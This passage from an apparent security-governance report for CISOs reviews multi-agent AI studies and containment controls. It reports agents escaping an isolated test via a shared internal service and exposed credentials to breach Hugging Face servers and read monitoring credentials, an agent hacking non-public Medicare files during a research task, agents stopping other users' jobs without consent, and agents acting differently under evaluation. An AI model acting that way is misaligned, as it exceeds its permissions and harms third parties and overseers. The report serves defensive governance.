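With six to 24 runs per model, some of the change in model rankings between workflows is noise. Ma and colleagues simulated how much noise to expect if the models' true ranking were the same in every workflow, and all ten correlations between pairs of workflows were below the typical simulated value. The failures also depend on different behaviours, such as looking up a policy, resisting pressure or keeping a caveat, so there is no obvious reason for one model to do best on all of them.

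The choice of model matters. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest failure rate, or tied for the lowest, in three workflows. But it disclosed restricted data in two thirds of its runs, so a company that chose it for its overall record would still need a permission check.

### Repairs and the automated auditor

EAIR also has a process for repairing workflows. An auditor agent reads the trace and the company's policies, reports where a rule failed and proposes a change. A second agent edits the workflow, and a third reviews the edit. The workflow then runs again on new cases. The agents are not allowed to replace the models, simplify the task or change the scoring.

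| Workflow | Repair | Failures in 20 new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Customer credits | The payment function checks the customer's total across all agents | 0 |
| Employee questions | Each request carries the employee's verified identity and permitted fields | 0 |
| Contract review | Signing requires evidence of a real legal review | 0 |
| Discount approval | A stricter check before the email goes out | 3 |
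| Incident report | An independent check of the evidence before the official cause | 0 |

Three failures in 100 runs is encouraging but limited evidence that the repairs work. All the repair tests used one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main experiments, Sol appeared only in the credits workflow, where it broke the cap in two of six runs, so the other four repairs have no earlier result from the same model for comparison. Zero failures in 20 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. The discount workflow still failed in 15% of runs, compared with 25% across ten models before the repair, and with so few runs the repair may have made no difference.

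Another limitation of the contract test is that all 20 contracts were defective. The repaired workflow correctly sent every one to a person, but a workflow that always did so would have scored just as well. The test therefore does not show whether the repaired workflow would still let a sound contract through.

The repairs to credits and employee questions are the most convincing because ordinary software enforces them. In one new run, an agent wrote the employee's identity into the text of its request, and the software rejected it because the required fields were missing. A real payment system would also have to check the total and record the payment in a single step. Otherwise, two agents could both read a total of $20 and each pay another $20.

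Fixing one rule left other problems in the workflow. New audits of the 100 repaired runs produced 30 findings beyond the original failures. Ma and colleagues classified 14 as related risks, 14 as operational failures and two as unproven. In one recurring pattern, the finance agent rejected a credit and another agent then paid it under its own authority. The new check did not block the payment because the customer's total stayed below $40.

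Ma and colleagues gave the auditor 100 traces, and it flagged all 44 that contained a planted failure. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56. Those problems may be real, since a trace without the planted failure can contain another one, and a separate language model judged all 37 findings on these traces to have adequate support. But without a full human review of those findings, it is hard to know how much time a security department would waste on bad reports.

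The auditor had to follow a strict report format, citing and quoting specific steps in the trace. Software could match the citations to the trace for 80 of its 81 findings, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model was given a simple prompt. The model flagged all 44 planted failures in both cases, so the strict format made findings easier to check but did not improve detection. A matching citation proves only that the quoted step exists, and someone still has to judge whether it supports the conclusion.

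Results also depended on the auditor's model. With Grok 4.20 Reasoning, the auditor flagged only 18 of the 44 planted failures, often declaring a trace clean before the output of its search commands had arrived. Even the best version took about seven minutes and 300,000 input tokens per trace. At that speed, the retailer could audit a sample of refunds or investigate a complaint, but it couldn't hold every €60 payment until the audit finished.

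### When no agent is responsible for the whole

EAIR mostly compares groups of agents with other groups, so it can't show whether one agent would have done better. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with a team of nine on the same programming task. Each team had eight coders and a manager that split up the work, all running on the same model. The researchers tested five Claude models, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and team design.

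One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The researchers chose the data so that no program could do both, which forced the agents to favour either safety or cost.

Programs written by teams generally caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task therefore poorly predicted its gap on the other.

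Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group leave a problem to one another even though each would have dealt with it alone. Coders in a team tested the finished program on real data less often than coders working alone. When they did notice that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it, and some treated the problem as outside their assignment. A CISO would usually want agents to stay within their assignments, but this becomes dangerous when no agent's assignment covers the finished product.

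A statistical analysis supports this explanation. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. These three behaviours account for 84% of the gap, although the analysis can't prove that they caused it. The language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence. The link was much weaker on the news task.

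The researchers tried a group chat, reviews by other agents and reviews focused on safety, but none consistently closed the gap. The most dependable remedy had two parts. The manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. Either part alone worked less consistently.

The retailer's refund workflow has a similar weakness, because no agent is responsible for the rule of one refund per order. Telling all four agents to "watch for duplicate refunds" would resemble the shared responsibility that failed in the experiments. The payment server would be a better choice than a designated agent for enforcing this rule, because software can check it exactly. A designated agent makes more sense for rules that need judgement, such as requiring a customer's story to be consistent with the tracking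 data.

### When each agent serves a different person

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that each serve a different person and compete for a limited resource, unlike agents in a team, which share a goal. It compares a single coordinator serving all users with a separate agent for each user, across 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models, usually with 20 runs per scenario for each arrangement.

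| Setting | What the users share | Measure | One coordinator | Separate agents that can message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs | A computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Test machines before a deadline | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

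The figures are for Claude Opus 5. In the fourth setting, which involved group meals and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did across the models tested.

In the research setting, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the bookings setting, users' agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the request reached that agent before it ordered in only 47% to 67% of runs. A trace that records only sent messages would make the late requests look as if they had arrived in time.

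GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, even though it harmed the other users. A CISO should treat this as an availability failure, and ordinary permissions could prevent it by letting each agent stop only its own user's jobs. A Claude model judged whether the other user had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

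The remedies also differed by setting. In the research setting, adding a lead agent helped, and a lead told to rank jobs by value outperformed the coordinator in teams of four and eight. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. For group orders, letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference. When a software check blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's previously failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the check.

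The retailer may face this problem when customers send their own agents, each seeking the best result for one person. For example, a sale might leave 50 replacement parcels for 80 complaints. The retailer can't put a lead agent in charge of its customers' agents, but it can enforce an order of priority in its own stock system.

### Does connecting agents always add risk?

An extra agent can catch errors, so adding one does not always make a workflow less safe. In EAIR's discount workflow, wrong information appeared in 96 of 150 runs, and in 60 of those a later step stopped it before it reached the customer. The sales agent, which decided whether to send the email, stopped it in 35 of those 60.

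In the contract workflow, the errors rarely made it all the way through:

| What happened to the bad clause | Runs |
|---|---|
| The reviewer fully detected it | 75 |
| The reviewer did not, but some warning survived in the summary | 126 |
| The warning disappeared, but the process stopped at approval | 33 |
| The failure continued through approval | 6 |
| Total | 240 |

The coordinator chose the wrong reviewer in 149 runs, but only six runs completed the full cascade. Many of the other misrouted reviews still missed the most important defect and gave the approver less information.

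Adding an agent gave little protection in the employee workflow, where the assistant stopped only three of 73 disclosures. The assistant's job was to relay the answer, and it had no list of what the employee could see. The sales agent, by contrast, had the explicit option to hold the email. An extra agent seems most useful when it has independent information and can stop the process.

More communication between agents can also lower their success rate. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message one another succeeded in 81% of comparable runs, against 70% for those that could. The agents without messaging still shared the calendar and patient notes, which apparently gave them enough to coordinate. Anthropic tested groups of four agents in which each agent had some facts the others lacked. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time, and groups of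 other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right close to 100% of the time.

Groups of agents also do useful work that one agent might not. Anthropic had 45 agents search open-source software for security flaws and share what they found. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21, and only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The comparison favors the group, which used about four times as much computing and could search more of the code. Within the same parts of the code, the two approaches used a similar amount of computing per flaw. Defenders still have a reason to use both, because the two sets of flaws overlapped so little.

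A single refund agent would have the whole case and might be less likely to lose a caveat than several connected agents. But it would also read customers' messages, search the customer database and issue payments, so one successful prompt injection could affect all three. Separate agents with narrow permissions limit that damage but create handoffs where a rule can fail. For refunds, having ordinary software carry out a fixed plan avoids much of this trade-off.

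If the retailer instead adds a fifth agent to check refunds, that agent should query the tracking system itself and be able to block a payment. If it receives only the support agent's reason, "parcel lost", it can't check whether that is true.

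## Limiting agents whose risks cannot be estimated

The retailer can predict roughly how many parcels will go missing. If it ships 100,000 a year, loses about 1% of them and refunds €60 for each lost parcel, it can budget about €60,000. It has no comparable figure for how often its agents will pay refunds they shouldn't.

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where people can work out a probability, from "uncertainty", where they can't. Security departments use "risk" for both and often score it by multiplying likelihood by severity, but for most agents the likelihood is a guess.

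One reason these risks cannot be estimated is that nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do. Reid and colleagues note that conventional risk assessment calls for such a list before deployment. Many agents never get past the experimental stage because assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe. Past failures are also a poor guide, because public databases mostly contain the dramatic ones and companies tend not to disclose those they catch internally.

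Averages are also misleading for agent failures, unlike for lost parcels, because attackers look for weaknesses, a supplier can change the model overnight, and copies of one agent share its flaws. A company could see no errors for a year and then hundreds of identical ones in one morning.

Testing only partly reduces this uncertainty. If an agent handles n test cases without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 test refunds without an error, that limit is 0.3%. At that rate, an agent making 100 refunds an hour around the clock would get about seven wrong a day. The limit holds only if live cases resemble the tests, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations.

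Narrow agents are easier to assess. The retailer could run several thousand old screenshots through the sub-agent that extracts text. This would give a useful error rate, but not for screenshots that an attacker has designed to mislead the sub-agent.

### Containment, prevention and detection

Containment means setting limits that bound the harm an agent can do, whatever it decides. If an incident has probability p and can cost at most L, the expected loss is at most p × L, which never exceeds L even if the incident is certain. A company that can't estimate p can therefore still limit its expected loss by choosing L.

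| | What it changes | Example in the refund workflow | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | How often an agent goes wrong | A model that more often ignores instructions in screenshots | Anticipating the ways it can go wrong |
| Detection | How soon someone notices | An alert when refunds double within an hour | Someone acting on the alert in time |
| Containment | How much harm can follow | A payment server that stops at a daily total | The limit covering every route to the harm |

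Some measures serve two of these purposes. Removing the billing agent's database access, for example, makes a leak both less likely and smaller. Containment does not remove the need for the other two, because an agent that stays within its limits can still make the same small mistake every day.

### Ways to limit an agent

Making an agent's actions reversible is the easiest limit to start with. The billing agent could schedule each refund for the following day instead of paying at once. Staff could then cancel the payment if anyone noticed an error within 24 hours, and customers are used to waiting for card refunds. Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending data to another company or agreeing a deal that the other side has started to fulfil.

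The system that receives a request should enforce limits on amounts, as the payment server does with its €100 limit on single refunds. The retailer also needs a limit on the daily total, counted across all agents that spend the same money. The customer database could similarly refuse to return more than, say, 300 records a day to the records agent.

Fixed rules can also decide which actions go ahead. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe software that sits between agents and their tools and decides without using a language model:

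1. If any rule forbids the action, the software refuses it.
2. Otherwise, if a rule requires review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule covers the action, the software sends it to a person.
3. Otherwise, the software allows it.

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| €60 refund; the delivery supplier reports the parcel lost | Allow |
| €60 refund; the delivery supplier has not replied | Send to a person |
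| Second refund on the same order | Refuse |
| €60 gift voucher, which no rule mentions | Send to a person |

In 60,000 synthetic cases that the researchers generated, the software was right about 99% of the time and never allowed an action it should have stopped, though real requests may be messier. The researchers also tested 150 cases, based on EU and Austrian regulation, that two people had labelled independently. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, agreed with the two people more closely than the fixed rules did, because the rules were more cautious. In a company, that caution would mean more work for human reviewers.

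Separate environments keep a failure in one from spreading to the others. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide recommends putting high-risk agents in their own domains and denying agents write access to logs, so that a compromised agent can't erase the record of its actions. A test copy of the billing agent should have no route to the real payment system. Services shared between environments, such as a login system or a software store, need particular attention because they can become that route.

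The guide also recommends increasing autonomy in stages. The billing agent might spend its first month preparing refunds for an employee to pay, then pay refunds of up to €20 itself, and later up to €100. The retailer should decide in advance how well the agent must perform to advance a stage and which failures would send it back. Changing the model should probably also send the agent back a stage, since its record reflects the old model's performance.

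Finally, the company needs a tested way to halt its agents. Shutting down the support agent may leave its sub-agents running. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown on to them and giving each a time limit in case that fails. Cutting off access at the tools is more dependable, because the payment server can reject all requests however many copies of an agent are still running. In a drill, the retailer could measure the time between the order to stop and the last payment, and check that employees can handle refunds by hand while the agents are stopped. Someone with the authority to order a shutdown also has to be available at any hour.

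### What a daily cap is worth

Suppose an agent can make 100 payments an hour of up to $50 each, and starts paying the wrong people. It could lose up to $5,000 an hour. CISOs in the Trellix survey reported by Pogorelec estimated 15 hours for detection and response, so the loss could reach 15 × $5,000 = $75,000.

With a cap of $1,000 a day, the agent reaches the limit after 20 payments, or 12 minutes. If the 15 hours include midnight, the cap resets and the agent can pay out another $1,000, so the most it can lose is $2,000. A cap on any 24-hour period, rather than on each calendar day, would keep the loss to $1,000.

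The benefit of a cap depends on how long the failure lasts:

| Time until someone stops the agent | Largest loss without a cap | Largest loss with $1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hours | $75,000 | $2,000 |
| 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning | $300,000 | $4,000 |
| 60 days | $7.2 million | $61,000 |

The last row shows why a company with caps still needs detection. A daily cap only limits how fast money leaves, so an agent that nobody stops will eventually lose a lot. The cap can also help with detection, because staff have an obvious reason to investigate when an agent suddenly hits it after 12 minutes.

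A cap can block legitimate payments. If the agent normally makes $3,000 of them a day, a $1,000 cap would block two thirds of that amount, and the company would have to raise the cap, accept delays or have employees pay the rest. The calculation also does not carry over to harm that has no natural unit. A limit of 300 customer records a day bounds the number of people affected by a leak but not how badly each is harmed, and one of those records may belong to someone hiding from a violent former partner.

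### What human approval can and can't do

A company could have an employee approve every payment instead. If each approval takes one minute, 100 payments an hour would need 100 minutes of review, enough to occupy two people almost full time. Around the clock, that adds up to 40 hours of review a day.

That review would probably be poor. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong one arrives every ten hours, and the reviewers are right to approve all the others. Besides the habit of approving without reading, Reid and colleagues warn of a gradual loss of the skill to judge the work. This loss can go unnoticed for a long time because nothing visibly fails.

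Approval works better for the few steps that are both serious and hard to reverse. If only five payments an hour need it, a reviewer can spend five minutes on each and use less than half the hour. The company has to write the rule that selects those steps. The Australian Signals Directorate advises against leaving that choice to the agent, which could treat its own mistake as routine. A payment threshold also needs a rule against splitting, or an agent could avoid a review that starts at $100 by making three payments of $45.

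Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load per reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company slows or pauses the agents, or adds reviewers, instead of expecting the same people to work faster. They also recommend planting known errors among the requests. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the company knows that approval stops roughly 60% of errors of that kind, which is a much better basis for a decision than knowing only that approval is required.

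### What the CISO loses when others run the agents

Most of these limits depend on the company being able to change the agents or the systems they use. The CISO therefore has fewer controls with each step through Reid and colleagues' three tiers of governance.

| Who governs the agents | Example from the refund workflow | What the CISO can do | What the CISO loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Records and billing agents | Change, test, record and stop every agent | Nothing in principle |
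| Several organisations, under agreed rules | Delivery supplier's agent | Limit the retailer's own agents; enforce the contract | The power to inspect, test, stop or reverse the other side's work alone |
| No common authority | Assistants that customers send | Limit the retailer's own agents; refuse to deal | Also agreed records, a dispute procedure and a reliable way to know who is behind an agent |

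The support agent is an awkward case because its supplier runs it. Reid and colleagues treat a company and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent, which keeps the agent in the first tier, but the retailer's CISO still has to ask the vendor for some of the controls.

Reid and colleagues give an example of what a company loses when it shares governance. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000. Several days into the negotiation, it realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Within one organisation, someone could cancel the order, but here the seller may already have acted on it, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

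An agreement can replace some of the lost control through cancellation periods, joint tests and records that each side signs. It can also define terms so that the two sides' agents don't use the same word for different things. For example, the retailer and its delivery supplier could agree that "lost" means ten days without a scan.

Without a common authority, even counting the other agents is difficult. Reid and colleagues cite research on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where investigators linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. Someone with a hundred agents could get around a limit of one refund per agent, but not a limit of one refund per order.

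A company can also end up in this tier without deciding to. A service desk built for human customers starts dealing with unknown agents as soon as customers send their AI assistants, which don't have to identify themselves. The limits that the retailer enforces in its own payment server and database work in all three tiers, so they are the best place to start.

### Two intrusions in 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents test these ideas from the side of organisations that had not deployed the agents at all.

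| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents were doing | Cybersecurity tests | Research into public medicine spending |
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | June |
| OpenAI noticed | 19 July | August |
| OpenAI told those affected | 20 July | 10 September |

In the first case, OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out while trying to solve the test tasks. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

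The separation failed because the agents could all reach one internal service, which they used to exchange messages and then to get out. The halt also came late. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July after finding signs of a serious compromise. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. With a rule written in advance, such as stopping every run when supposedly separate agents start exchanging messages, the staff would not have had to decide whether to stop the evaluation.

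Axios reports that the agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its monitoring tool. An agent might disable detection systems it can reach, which is another reason to keep the two apart.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests, and the research model was a prototype that the company did not plan to release. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a commercial agent would break out, but it is better evidence that isolation can fail even at a company that studies the problem.

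Hugging Face could control how much access each user's credential gave, how quickly it found and cancelled exposed credentials, and how far an intruder could move from one server to the rest, but it had no control over the model, the tests or the decision to continue them. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI got in touch, so its own detection mattered more than any warning from the company running the agents.

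The Medicare case began with an ordinary task. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research team had asked an agent to look into public spending on medicine, and that the agent tried different techniques until it got into files that were not public. The portal holds non-sensitive statistics. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

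The Australian government could have kept its non-public files on a separate system from its public statistics, or set an alarm for any access to them. It could also have made itself easier to warn. OpenAI sent its notice to a general government mailbox, and the notice took five days to reach the national cyber security centre. Whether OpenAI should have reported sooner depends partly on its legal duties, but any organisation can publicise a security address widely.

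At least ten weeks passed between the intrusion and the email. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker that companies should assume they can't see what their agents do without dedicated monitoring. The delay is at least as strong a reason to limit agents as to monitor them, because limits work while nobody is watching. It also suggests that 15 hours is optimistic for an agent that causes harm outside its owner's systems, where the owner's alarms may never go off.

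The retailer's own agent could also be the intruder, so an agent that needs only the delivery supplier's tracking system and the customer inbox should have no network access to anything else.

### The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks

The agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate's guide belong to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. The guide's case for limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks runs roughly as follows, though it gives the reasons in different places:

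1. Agents sometimes behave in ways their developers didn't intend. An agent told to keep a server running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
2. Tests, standards and security products are not yet good enough to show how often this will happen.
3. Autonomy and connections can turn a small flaw into a large failure, faster than people can follow.
4. An organisation therefore can't count on predicting or catching every serious failure.
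5. If the task is low-risk and non-sensitive, the organisation can tolerate a failure it didn't predict or catch.
6. So, until the methods mature, organisations should use agents only for such tasks and expand from there.

The first four steps are well supported, including by the two incidents. The fifth is weaker because giving an agent a low-risk task doesn't limit what it can access. An agent researching public spending, which is about as low-risk as tasks get, ended up in a government system. The argument holds only if the agent can't do more than its task requires. The guide recommends mechanisms to keep agents on approved low-risk work from moving into riskier activities, but a reader who remembers only the main advice would miss that.

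"Low-risk" also needs a definition. The guide suggests classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Since the likelihood is usually unknown, a CISO would do better to rely on the other two and consider the most damage the agent could do with all its permissions.

Several low-risk tasks can also add up to a high-risk one. Suppose one agent answers customers' emails, a second updates their addresses and a third sends replacements for lost parcels. Each task is clerical, and each mistake costs about €60. Together, the agents let anyone who can write a convincing email redirect goods to a new address. The guide recognises that risks arise from interactions, but companies that approve agents one at a time can miss them. These companies should assess what connected agents can do together.

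Another objection is that companies already give agents high-impact work. In EY's survey, about a fifth of organisations let agents start financial transactions. The advice could still be right, since many companies can take the same bad risk at once. But many CISOs are no longer deciding whether to allow such agents, and the guide's long list of controls will help them more than its main advice. Some of those controls, such as human approval before deleting critical records, make sense only if agents sometimes do high-impact work.

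Waiting to deploy agents also has drawbacks, because customers wait longer for refunds, employees spend their days on routine cases, and human clerks make mistakes too. Security departments may need agents themselves, since 79% of the CISOs in the Trellix survey expect an AI-assisted attack within a year. The guide recommends that organisations put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, but this is harder for a retailer with thin margins to accept than for an intelligence agency.

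These costs are usually easier to estimate than the cost of a failure, so a simple comparison can favour deployment just because only one side has numbers. A cap on losses partly corrects this. If an agent saves $300 a day and its worst incident costs $2,000, the company loses money only if such incidents happen about once a week or more. A CISO who can't say whether they will happen once a year or once a decade may still be confident that they won't happen weekly. For an agent that can leak the whole customer database, the CISO can't make this comparison, and the agencies' caution seems right.

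### What CISOs say they do

*CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes new guardrails against agents with too many privileges, which suggests that CISOs are trying to limit agents while keeping them useful. According to *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (Damore, 2026), more than 30 CISOs met weekly in early 2026 through the CyberRisk Collaborative, a network for security leaders, and turned their discussions into a toolkit. It covers governance, security controls, monitoring and operational risk. Advice that practitioners wrote for one another may be more realistic than a vendor's, but it doesn't show what their companies have done.

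Surveys suggest that organizations' security practices lag behind the risks of AI agents. In the Trellix survey, 78% of CISOs included agents and other machine identities in their definition of insider risk, and 89% had increased their focus on insider risk over the past year. But 68% said their policies don't address AI risks very well, and 52% had no insider-risk strategy in operation. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, few organizations automatically blocked agents that exceeded their scope.

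Companies may be containing agents by giving them less to do, which such questions miss. Reid and colleagues found two common patterns in mid-2026. Inside companies, agents mostly did work that a person or a program could check, such as writing code. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow jobs and strict procedures, and often could only answer from approved documents. The researchers thank only ten people for the consultations behind these findings, so the patterns may not be general. They make economic sense, though, because a company that can't estimate an agent's risk can still get the agent approved by limiting what it can do.

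## What compliance requires and who is accountable

Limits can keep a failure small, but the retailer may still have to report it, prove that its precautions were reasonable and say who accepted the risk. It helps to separate four terms that people often use interchangeably:

- Security: the protection that systems and information actually have.
- Compliance: meeting the laws, contracts and policies that apply.
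- Assurance: evidence that lets an outsider check a claim about security or compliance.
- Accountability: having to answer for an outcome and bear the consequences.

A company can easily have one without another.

| Situation | What the retailer has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The payment server enforces every limit, but the retailer never signed the data-processing contract that EU law requires with its software supplier | Security | Compliance |
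| The retailer took reasonable precautions and reported on time, but a new kind of attack exposed home addresses | Compliance | Security |
| The caps have worked for a year, but nobody kept records of them | Security | Assurance |
| The CISO has to answer for marketing's unknown agent but can't switch it off | Accountability | Control |

A company with good security could still lose a court case over a data leak if its records are poor. In 2023, in a case about data hacked from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a leak does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its measures were appropriate.

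Formal policies are also weak evidence of security. Geller reports that nearly three quarters of firms in an EY survey require human involvement in important decisions, but quotes EY's caution that "formal governance and operational effectiveness are not the same thing."

### Law, contracts and voluntary guidance

The rules a CISO hears about differ in how binding they are. Laws such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, bind the retailer whether it agrees or not. Contractual standards bind it because it signed a contract. For example, the card companies' security standard, PCI DSS, applies through the retailer's contract with its bank and requires it to keep audit logs of its card systems for 12 months. Voluntary guidance, including nearly everything NIST publishes, doesn't directly bind any private company.

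Voluntary guidance can still matter after an incident. The GDPR tells companies to consider the "state of the art" when they choose security measures, so a regulator may compare those measures with published guidance. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's cybersecurity framework to AI, could likewise become a benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' notes.

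ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Companies adopt it voluntarily, but a customer can make it a condition of a contract. An auditor checks whether the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, and corrects problems. The certificate covers this management system, not a particular agent. A buyer should read its scope, because a supplier might have certified only one office or product line. Certification doesn't prove compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European technical standards for the Act were running late, which the law firm Cooley gives as the main reason the EU postponed many of the Act's duties.

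### The duties that reach a company using agents

| Rule | Whom it reaches | Main duties | Evidence from an agent workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Companies using "high-risk" AI, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Human oversight, monitoring, incident reports, logs for at least six months | Named reviewers, their interventions, logs |
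| GDPR, Articles 32–34 | Organisations that handle personal data | Appropriate security; notice to the authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Whose data went where, and through which agent |
| NIS2, the EU cybersecurity directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including couriers and cloud providers | Security measures that extend to suppliers; early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72, final report a month later | Time of detection, services affected, suppliers involved |
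| DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Register of technology suppliers; first report within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Which agents depend on which suppliers; when staff classified the incident |
| US securities rules adopted in 2023 | Companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Disclosure within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material to investors | Size of the harm; when and why managers made that decision |
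| FINRA rules | US brokers | Supervision and record-keeping, whatever the technology | Each agent's authority, actions and approvals |

FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, created no new rules for agents in its 2026 oversight report. It named risks such as agents acting beyond the user's intended authority and multi-step work that is hard to trace. It suggested that firms track agents' actions and decide where a person must be involved.

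The AI Act calls a company that uses an AI system under its own authority a deployer, and a company that develops a system or sells it under its own name a provider. *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. After a serious incident, deployers must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities.

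The duty to keep logs covers only those that companies have "under their control". In the refund workflow, the software supplier holds four of the nine records. Even if the law treated refunds as high-risk, the retailer could keep every log the rule requires and still not have the customer's message.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the evidence needed beyond an organization chart to prove human oversight: a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that triggers intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

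Refund handling is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 26 will not apply to the retailer's workflow even after December 2027. But the retailer could accidentally change that if a manager told the support agent to score how well Lena, the customer-service employee, handles complaints, because evaluating workers' performance is on the list. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026, includes the rule that a company takes over the provider's duties, including a formal conformity assessment, if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The original supplier must help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers were not to turn its product into a high-risk system.

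That rule doesn't fit agents well, because a single sentence of instructions can change an agent's purpose. Changing the purpose of ordinary software usually takes a project, which the legal team may hear about.

According to Cooley, high-risk systems already on the market before the deadline are mostly exempt from the new duties until someone significantly changes their design. Because agents are updated often, regulators will have to decide whether replacing an agent's model counts as such a change.

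Some of the Act already applies: since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This requirement covers the support agent, which writes to customers.

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches may also change, but it remains the law until the EU institutions agree. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) explains that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wants to allow 96 hours. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the European Commission's original proposal would also limit notice to breaches likely to put people at high risk. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' position on 21 October, but White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that negotiations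 could not start until Parliament had settled its own.

### A leak through the delivery supplier's agent

Suppose the software supplier updates the support agent's model on a Thursday. The agent starts pasting each customer's whole message, including name and home address, into its queries to the delivery supplier, although the retailer's rule allows only the order number and postcode. The delivery supplier's agent stores the queries and, over the weekend, quotes some of them in replies to another shop. The delivery supplier's staff confirm what has happened on Monday at 11:00 and tell the retailer on Tuesday at 15:00. By then the support agent has sent out messages from 1,200 customers.

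Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf.

| Company | Role under the GDPR | Role under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Controller | Deployer of the support agent; usually both provider and deployer of the agents it built |
| Software supplier | Processor, but a controller if it uses the messages for its own purposes | Provider of the support agent |
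| Company that supplies the model | Usually a further processor under the software supplier | Provider of the model |
| Delivery supplier | Usually controller of its own delivery records | Deployer of its agent |

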